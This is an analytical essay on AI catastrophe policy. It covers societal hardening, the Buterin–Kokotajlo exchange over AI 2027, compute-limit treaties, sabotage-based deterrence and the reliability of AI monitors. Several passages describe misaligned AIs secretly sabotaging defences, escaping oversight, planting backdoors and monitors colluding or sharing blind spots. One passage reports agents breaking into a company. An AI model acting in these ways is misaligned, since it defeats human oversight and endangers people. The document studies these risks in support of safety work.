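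In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue for hardening because AI will spread, and limits on what developers build and release become less workable as the number of developers grows. Once many people have an AI ability, society can still reduce the harm it does by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For an attack on a power grid, that might mean prosecuting people who prepare one, keeping the control computers off the internet, and storing spare transformers. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues uses "resilience" for a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to such harms.

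Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go further in *AI as Normal Technology* and make resilience their main policy against catastrophe. They argue that a model writing an email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords, so the best defences are in mail filters and browsers. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. They are confident partly because they expect AI to take decades to change the economy, since organisations adapt slowly. A world with AGI running everywhere after five years would have changed faster than they forecast, so it could use their advice about where to put defences but would have much less time to install them.

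### The exchange over AI 2027

In July 2025 Buterin tested his programme against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. The scenario has two endings. In the worse one, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes that its superintelligent AI is aligned. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reproduced Buterin's criticism with his own replies, and other researchers joined the discussion.

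Buterin objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are today. In the same scenario, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that a world that can do that can also defend itself against disease, hacking and persuasion. He left aside whether superintelligence would come as soon as the scenario has it and whether it would be hostile.

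**Disease.** Buterin estimated that better air could cut transmission 4-fold, immediate warnings to infected people 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop measles, but only if the defences were installed nearly everywhere. If a share f of transmission happens where the defences work and the rest where there are none, a patient who would have infected R people instead infects R(1 − f + f/18) on average. For an outbreak to shrink, that number must be below one, which requires f to exceed about 71% for the first strain of Covid (R around 3) and about 99% for measles (R around 15). Buterin expected AI to do the installing. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. He added that defences need not be perfect, since a high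 chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

**Hacking.** An AI that finds bugs gives attackers an advantage while only they have it. Once developers have it too, they can find the bugs before they release the software, or prove mathematically that critical code does what they specified. Buterin's evidence that software is becoming more secure is thin, because it is a trend line of falling bug rates that an AI research tool compiled for him. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write secure code, then superintelligence is far weaker than the scenario assumes.

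To protect people from super-persuaders, Buterin wanted them to have AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. Each person would then have the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He admitted that these AIs could not reach everyone in time, but thought they might reach the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions mattered most.

Buterin wrote that any of this can work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run the physical defences, Consensus-1 cannot hack all those defences at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

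Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that a well-prepared rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including one that uses bioweapons. His main answer was that the story contains no such rival. OpenBrain merges with its competitors or drives them out of business, and the Chinese company's AIs are misaligned too. The AIs that people would ask to design the filters, vaccines and analysers are the ones planning the attack, or their offshoots. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, added that those AIs could fail to produce any defence that would stop them, or produce a poor one. He thought that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs by similar methods on similar data.

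Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, thought people might catch such sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have evidence against the AI and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo compared this with the public's view of OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten ways for the company to guard against concentration of power, and although it would be doing few or none of them, hardly anyone would take that as proof of bad intent. A misaligned AI could likewise fund plenty of showy defensive work and neglect the work that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that a whole company has far more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company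 that distrusted its AI at every level, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees did not.

They also disagreed about time. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to cost more than three months. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because building a robot army or replacing a country's infrastructure takes years. Let A be the time an attacker needs to prepare, L the defenders' lag, and D the time it takes them to install a defence. The defence is ready if

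L + D < A.

If the lag is six months and installation takes a year, the defences will be ready in time only if the attacker needs more than eighteen months. Building a robot army might take that long, but making a pathogen probably would not. Defences already in place before the dangerous AI exists don't depend on this timing, which is a good reason to install the air filters now.

Defences against disease and hacking would not by themselves win a war. Kokotajlo wrote that France might have a power grid that no AI can hack and still have to fight a huge force of robots built in the United States and China. For the same reason, he disagreed with Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He would tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful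 ones at any given time were aligned. On this point, his view is closer than Buterin's to LeCun's idea of police.

Yudkowsky questioned whether people build the needed defenses in practice. If defensive AI always keeps ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? One missing product is weak evidence, but Peterson and colleagues had noticed the same habit of neglect in computer security.

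Buterin showed that the scenario requires one AI to become very powerful and every other capable AI to be hostile, captured or too far behind. His critics showed how much his argument relies on the second-best AI being independent and trustworthy. Open-weight models are only a short way behind closed ones, which supports his argument about capability but is little evidence of whether people could trust those models if they were superintelligent.

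### Why not rely on one good AI

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak argues against responding to the critics by putting all the effort into making the leading AI good. He weighs keeping AI with trusted parties (control) against spreading it widely (distribution). He accepts narrow restrictions against measurable dangers, but is wary of anything that hands more control to a "good" AI, reduces competition among developers, or reserves advanced AI for a chosen few.

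His first reason is democratic. He thinks Americans' civil liberties are better off for Edward Snowden's leaks, but he would not want an AI that decides for itself when to leak secrets. Second, an official who suspects a plot can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, while an AI on a classified network sees only what its users show it and may not realise that its task is part of a seizure of power. Third, armies and spy agencies want systems that follow predictable rules and will press for models that seldom refuse an order, so an AI's good character is likely to be weakest where a plotter would most want to use it.

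Barak would instead use AIs as watchdogs. An AI that follows narrow rules and has little context can still inspect well, even if it would make a poor hero. The people in charge can let it read secret files and then erase its memory, and nobody can hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. Legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens would therefore need strong AIs of their own.

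This depends on what Barak calls "bounded misalignment". Today's models cheat, cut corners and misread instructions, he says, but their failures stay related to the task. A model told to do X may do it badly, but it does not pretend to do X while secretly pursuing a different goal. If that continues, an AI and a monitor with different tasks will have no shared goal to give them a reason to collude, so adding monitors catches more failures, and a monitor can safely be stronger than the AI it watches. Barak does not define the term precisely and admits that real scheming may emerge as models improve. He also expects misalignment to grow or shrink from one generation to the next as AIs help to build their successors, and he is optimistic, though not certain, that developers can make it shrink.

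Barak defends wide public access for safety as well as fairness. A North Korean intelligence officer may as well try an American model if he risks nothing worse than a refusal, but he has to reconsider if the company might detect him and unravel his plans. Barak also argues that the most dangerous uses of AI are inside laboratories and national-security agencies, where failures can go unnoticed, so a developer that trusts its model enough for those uses should be able to make it safe enough for the public.

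Barak works for OpenAI, which profits from wide access. His example also covers only part of the problem. The officer fears detection because the company can see what he types, but if he runs an open-weight model on his own computers, no company monitors his use. Barak's argument therefore also needs the defences that Buterin describes, including barriers that would stop even someone with expert advice from making a pathogen.

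Barak also sketches, as one possible path among many, how restriction could itself lead to disaster. Job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies keep it for their richest clients. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from general use. The best AIs now work only on national security and on building their successors. As rumours about them spread, China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and gives in to the temptation to strike first. Unlike in Herd's story of a ruthless owner, nobody sets out to conquer anything.

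### What the view needs to be true

The view allows for some AIs being unsafe. In the earlier example, where the number of groups with AGI doubled each year, the total risk over five years was 14%. If defenders stop half of the catastrophes, the risk falls to 7.5%, and if they stop 90%, it falls to 1.5%. To bring it down to 1%, they have to stop about 93.5%. If the number of groups doubles again in a sixth year, defenders have to stop nearly 97% from the start to keep the six-year total at 1%, and each further doubling roughly halves the share they can miss.

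To do that well, defenders would above all need most of the capable AIs to be trustworthy, at least to the extent of Barak's bounded misalignment. Those AIs would be the police, inspectors and engineers of the defences. If they are misaligned, the balance among AIs turns against people, and much of the hardening becomes suspect.

Some hardening needs less trust. People can measure whether a filter cleans the air, and can store food and spare parts without consulting a superintelligence. They can also use a much simpler program to check a proof that a program is secure. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Buterin's exchange, doubted even proof checking, because a superintelligence might exploit bugs in the checker or lead people to misunderstand what the proof established. His objection applies most to a very powerful AI, and it matters less if people build the checker and the most important defences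 before such an AI exists.

The AIs must also differ enough that no single flaw could disable them all or turn them all hostile at once, because the percentages above hold only if most defenders are still working when an attack comes. There must also be no attack that is both quick to prepare and decisive against a partly prepared world. And governments, companies and households must pay for filters, secure software and spare equipment even in years when nothing has gone wrong.

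## The view that powerful AI must be kept to a few supervised places

A third group doubts that defenders can meet those conditions year after year. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues call it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, they expect a period when AIs can attack before defenders have finished securing the targets. If one careless or hostile holder of AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of holders has to stay small, and somebody has to watch each of them.

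In the earlier example, the total risk over five years reached 14% as AGI spread from 5 groups to 80. If the number of groups stays at five, the total is 2.5%, and if supervision also halves each group's yearly risk, it is 1.2%. The difficult part is the measures a world would need to keep the number at five.

### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

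His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

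- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are strongly illegal.
- States have no reliable way to solve problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Tyre's example of a nuclear bomb made of metal and glass comes from Bostrom. In Bostrom's account, the physicist who discovers how to make the bomb cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. The government can confiscate glass, but pieces will remain for years. Punishment does not deter the residual, the people who would use the bomb anyway. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one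 in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. The state would have to catch every one of them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. Encryption would not prevent the monitoring, because the cameras would see what people typed.

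Surveillance does little to restrain governments. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, states face the same temptation to attack first as the owners in Herd's argument. Preventing such an attack requires a global authority strong enough to overrule states. Some dangers require both surveillance and a global authority. If one person could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

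Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the remedies would be worth their dangers, which include helping despots to stay in power. He argues against waiting for a clear threat because a system like the Panopticon would take years to build, and the warning might be hours or days. One could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that even this makes oppression more likely. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine of their own. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

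### Watching chips instead of people

Bostrom observes that restricting materials works well against some dangers but is useless once the materials are everywhere. AGI falls between the real atomic bomb, which needs scarce materials, and his imagined one made of glass. Developers of the most advanced AI need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from very few factories. As long as that is true, governments can monitor the chips without monitoring most people.

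The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes one way to do this. Anyone responsible for a large stock of chips would report how much AI computation it performs, first to a national agency and later also to an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Eventually the chips would transmit usage data themselves, both to those responsible and directly to the international agency. The agency and its member states would agree on a maximum amount of computation, and each state would make it law. Anyone working below the maximum but above a lower threshold would have to follow common safety standards. Countries that stayed out would be unable to buy the best hardware.

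MIRI's draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. These limits are strict. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI used 66 times the maximum to train GPT-5, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum.

To enforce the limits, inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners record each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. Owners may not declare every chip, so Scher and colleagues would check the register against factory and shipping records, electricity use, intelligence reports, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They reject the easier option of tracking only new chips. New chips will soon outnumber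 old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

The coalition would then move the chips into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Inspectors would check whether the chips in the buildings were training new AIs or only running existing ones. The inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking and allow fewer visits.

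### Where the limits wear away

The cap of 16 chips depends on how much computation a dangerous AI needs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The table shows how this would affect the cap if the decline continued and nobody changed the rules.

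| Years after the agreement | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run from the start | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

By the fifth year, anyone with half a million dollars could match, in a week, the largest training run the treaty originally allowed, and the new run would be small enough to need no approval. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, as Aguirre's agency may. To keep the original margin, however, they would have to cut the cap to less than one chip after three years, which would mean policing home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do that and think nobody should. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to verify such agreements, covers only specialised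 AI chips and leaves open whether people could break the rules with consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop the decline. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods. The treaty would still require monitoring some people, though far fewer than the Panopticon does.

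This is the hardest part to verify, because a better algorithm uses no electricity and occupies no building until somebody runs it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about 7-fold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. A method that needed few chips to begin with would escape the treaty altogether.

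A world in its fifth year of AGI would have a further problem, because the draft is meant to take effect before AGI can automate AI research. According to the draft, once an AI could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control the running of AI as well as the training, which is more invasive. In the thought experiment, that AI has been running in offices and ministries for years. Governments could fairly easily move the copies on company servers into supervised buildings, but they could not recall an open-weight model that people had downloaded or a copy that thieves had taken. A treaty signed that late could still stop the large training runs that might lead to superintelligence, but it would do much less about the AGIs already in circulation.

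### Deterrence by sabotage

A treaty also has to deal with countries that refuse to join or cheat. MIRI's coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects. Aguirre doubts that rivals would wait for a treaty. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that no institution today could house the development of AGI without inviting an immediate attack. He expects other powers to reason that the AGI threatens everybody if it is out of control, and its owner's adversaries if it is under control.

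Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use this fear as a restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that rushes to build superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of designing the next AIs. They think that at full speed it would probably end with nobody in control.

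Sabotage can escalate in steps. Spies first read the developers' messages. Hackers or bribed insiders then secretly spoil the training, so that the finished AI performs poorly and nobody knows why. If that is not enough, a state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Defence is difficult because a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another what would provoke each step, put large data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors. The inspectors might be AIs that report only whether a site follows the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets.

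Threats have little effect on terrorists, so the strategy relies on keeping AGI out of their hands. Governments would license chip exports, keep inventories of chips, and require chips that can report their location. Developers would guard their models' trained parameters against thieves and insiders, and block customers who tried to misuse the models. States would still compete within those limits, for example by building their own chip factories to depend less on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody would comply without the threat of force.

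Sabotage works as a deterrent only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to see, may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 took American officials by surprise in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to react, or in one of a dozen scattered laboratories. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can usually steal the method too. A government might therefore miss a real rush to build superintelligence, or attack needlessly after seeing China buy chips for a national cloud service.

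The second mistake may be common even among careful governments. Let q be the chance, judging from the evidence, that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Let L be the loss if it does, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. If sabotage always works, it pays when

qL > C.

A government that considers the loss ten times as bad as the retaliation will attack a project it thinks has a 10% chance of being a threat. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten attacks hit a project that was no threat.

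In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that inspections would make false alarms rarer. They are right that governments will be afraid with or without a doctrine. But under MAIM, governments are also supposed to improve their means of sabotage and regard its use as legitimate. Both lower C, so a weaker suspicion is enough to prompt sabotage. The proposal makes the world safer only if inspections improve the evidence enough to outweigh this effect.

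Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, raised a different difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This answer supports delay, which is a more modest goal than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja do say that they hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

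RAND researchers have proposed gentler alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and assurances. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to become more resilient, so that it has less reason to panic if a rival gets AGI first.

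All these strategies assume a few large, visible projects. Two governments can watch each other's biggest data centres. But if eighty groups in thirty countries had AGI and needed less hardware to run it every year, there would be too many to watch, and most would not be governments that others could threaten. Deterrence could still stop a superpower from racing to build superintelligence, but it would do little to restrain most of the other groups.

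### What governments have adopted

As of late 2026, no government appears to have signed a treaty like MIRI's or capped the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will did not exist, although tens of thousands of people had just signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. They suggest that states start with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement.

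Two existing measures resemble parts of these plans. The United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, though it does not forbid such training. Export controls may not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges it difficult to secure a shared system of controls against a member that later changes its mind. As for MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that governments do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation.

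### The AI nanny

An AI could also do the enforcing instead of governments. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed building one AI to keep the planet under control while people work out how to create superintelligence safely. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Goertzel calls this mildly superhuman, though most people would call it a superintelligence. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. Its makers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it. It would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work, and to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

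Goertzel, like Bostrom, argues that technology lets people do more and more damage with less and less skill and money, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. He thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing and that a permanent halt would be undesirable anyway. He thought a temporary AI guardian, or "nanny", would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps good values while redesigning itself without limit. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that holds off superintelligence for ever.

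He accepts that the plan would need something like a world government. Either the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now, or someone would have to install the nanny without their consent. The second option would be a pivotal act, except that the AI would stay in charge afterwards.

GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. Goertzel replied to similar complaints that an AI has no reason to drift from the goals its makers gave it, because "power corrupts" is a saying about human psychology. He had no perfect answer to the worry that the makers might state those goals badly. The nanny would have orders to listen when thoughtful people said it was misreading its instructions, but he admitted it might misread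 that order too.

His confidence also depended on the AI's designers writing its goals in explicitly. He allowed that turning an AGI into a nanny might be much harder if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked inside. Developers have only a weak understanding of the systems now closest to AGI, because they train these systems and cannot read their goals.

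## Can AIs be trusted to police other AIs?

LeCun's AI police, Barak's watchdogs and the software that interprets the recordings in Bostrom's Panopticon would all be AIs that watch other AIs. Probably only AIs could do this job. Human regulators typically deal with dozens of firms and thousands of transactions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that thousands of AI agents may interact millions of times a day, which is more than people can oversee. A person checking one interaction a minute could check 480 in an eight-hour day, so checking a million a day would take more than 2,000 people.

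Developers already rely on AI monitors. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents cooperated in breaking into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitoring system now watches all of Astra's tool use inside OpenAI and pages people who can stop the work. A similar system covers customers' use.

A world that depends on AI monitors needs them to be capable enough to recognise danger, different enough not to miss the same things, and loyal enough to report what they find.

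### Watching a more capable AI

A monitor will often be an older and less capable model than the AI it watches, because people have had longer to test it and learn whether to trust it. Researchers call the supervision of stronger AIs by weaker ones "scalable oversight". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies it through four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard".

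They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The site gives models Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The researchers then gave each model two more ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. If those ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when its rating equals Houdini's, and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues compared the game ratings with the models' general ability to see whether a more capable model gains more as a Guard or as a Houdini.

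| Game | What the Guard has to do | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
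| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column shows how well oversight would work if the supervised AI were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates come from trend lines. Oversight mostly fails, even though the estimates allow a Guard to vet a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next Guard. Debate scores higher only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time.

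The trends are more encouraging. In three of the games, extra ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini, so oversight improves if both sides advance together. In Backdoor Code it helps the Houdini more, but Engels and colleagues found that the stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, not better at hiding it. The evidence is also rather artificial, because the researchers told the models to play villains, the programs were short, and people could often see the faults at once. The models were also much weaker than today's.

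Some monitoring tasks have a skill ceiling, beyond which being more intelligent doesn't help an AI evade its monitor. In the same way, a perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, however intelligent the opponent. Proof checking is similar, because a simple program can do it. Judging whether a business plan conceals a plot has no obvious ceiling, so a gap in ability between the monitor and the AI it monitors matters much more.

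### What no monitor can promise

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully monitor a sufficiently advanced AI. Some of his reasons are that people think too slowly, react too late, and cannot follow what a very complex system is doing. These reasons are much weaker if the monitor is an AI that runs as fast as the AI it watches.

His other reasons apply to any monitor. Nobody can detect an ability before it appears. The only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them. An AI may behave well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. And cryptographers have proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that no practical test will reveal.

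Together these arguments show that no monitor can be guaranteed to catch every danger in advance, but not how often a good monitor would fail. A backdoor that nobody could find beforehand may still produce strange behaviour when someone uses it, and a fast monitor might contain the damage. In the earlier example, defenders had to stop about 93.5% of catastrophes to bring the five-year risk down to 1%. Yampolskiy's argument does not rule out that success rate, but gives no reason to expect it. The argument matters most for attacks that are over before anyone can respond, because stopping them requires recognising the preparations.

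### Blind spots that monitors share

If one monitor misses too many dangerous actions, an obvious remedy is to add more monitors. If three monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions and fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a **shared blind spot**, a kind of danger that all the monitors miss because their makers built them alike. Each monitor still misses 5%, but the three together miss about 2%, roughly 160 times as much as before.

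| Number of monitors | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, with a 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 48 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 50 |

Adding more monitors of the same kind after the second barely helps. The table is also based on dangerous actions occurring at random. An attacker who finds the monitors' shared blind spot can target it every time, and all of them will miss every attack.

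Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

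Agreement on a wrong answer is not quite the same as failing on the same questions, which is what matters for monitors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to measuring that. Their method builds on an older formula for how much two models' successes and failures coincide beyond chance:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

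Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected overlap is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to account for which wrong answers each model gives and how confident it is. Across 130 models, overlap rose with ability.

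They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In one case, a large Qwen model marking answers without a key passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates weaker models. A monitor would fail in the same way if it approved a dangerous plan because it missed the same flaw as the AI that wrote the plan.

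All this evidence comes from exam questions and, in one of Kim and colleagues' tests, from rating job applicants. Nobody was hiding anything from the models. The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed a question, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

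However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can't identify which model is right, but people who run monitors don't have to rely on one. They can investigate whenever any monitor raises an alarm, and then miss only what every monitor misses, though they will get more false alarms. Even this rule would not remove the blind spots that all models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered wrongly. Even if each model had independently missed 70% of the questions, there would probably be no question that all 37 missed. Some of the 160 may have a faulty answer key or just be very hard, but very hard questions are where one would want monitors to differ.

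Even with monitors from different companies, developers would therefore have to test whether the monitors miss the same planted dangers. They would also need some checks that don't rely on a language model, such as fixed spending limits or a person who phones the customer.

### Whether monitors would take the other side

An AI monitor can also detect a danger and choose not to report it. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has long argued that people can prevent such collusion even among superintelligent AIs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he proposes organising AIs like a well-run institution, so that no single AI runs the whole project. Some AIs compete to propose plans, others look for problems, people choose among the plans, specialised AIs carry them out in small steps, and separate AIs report on progress. He lists six circumstances that make collusion easier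 or harder.

| Collusion is easier when... | Collusion is harder when... |
|---|---|
| few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| the plot survives if some refuse | one refusal exposes the plot |
| the AIs have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| any AI can talk to any other | messages pass only through a few channels |
| they meet repeatedly and see what the others do | each acts once and sees little of the others |
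| they all know these facts about their situation | they lack that shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that developers can choose the right-hand column and often have other reasons to do so. For example, they already want independent critics because critics improve answers.

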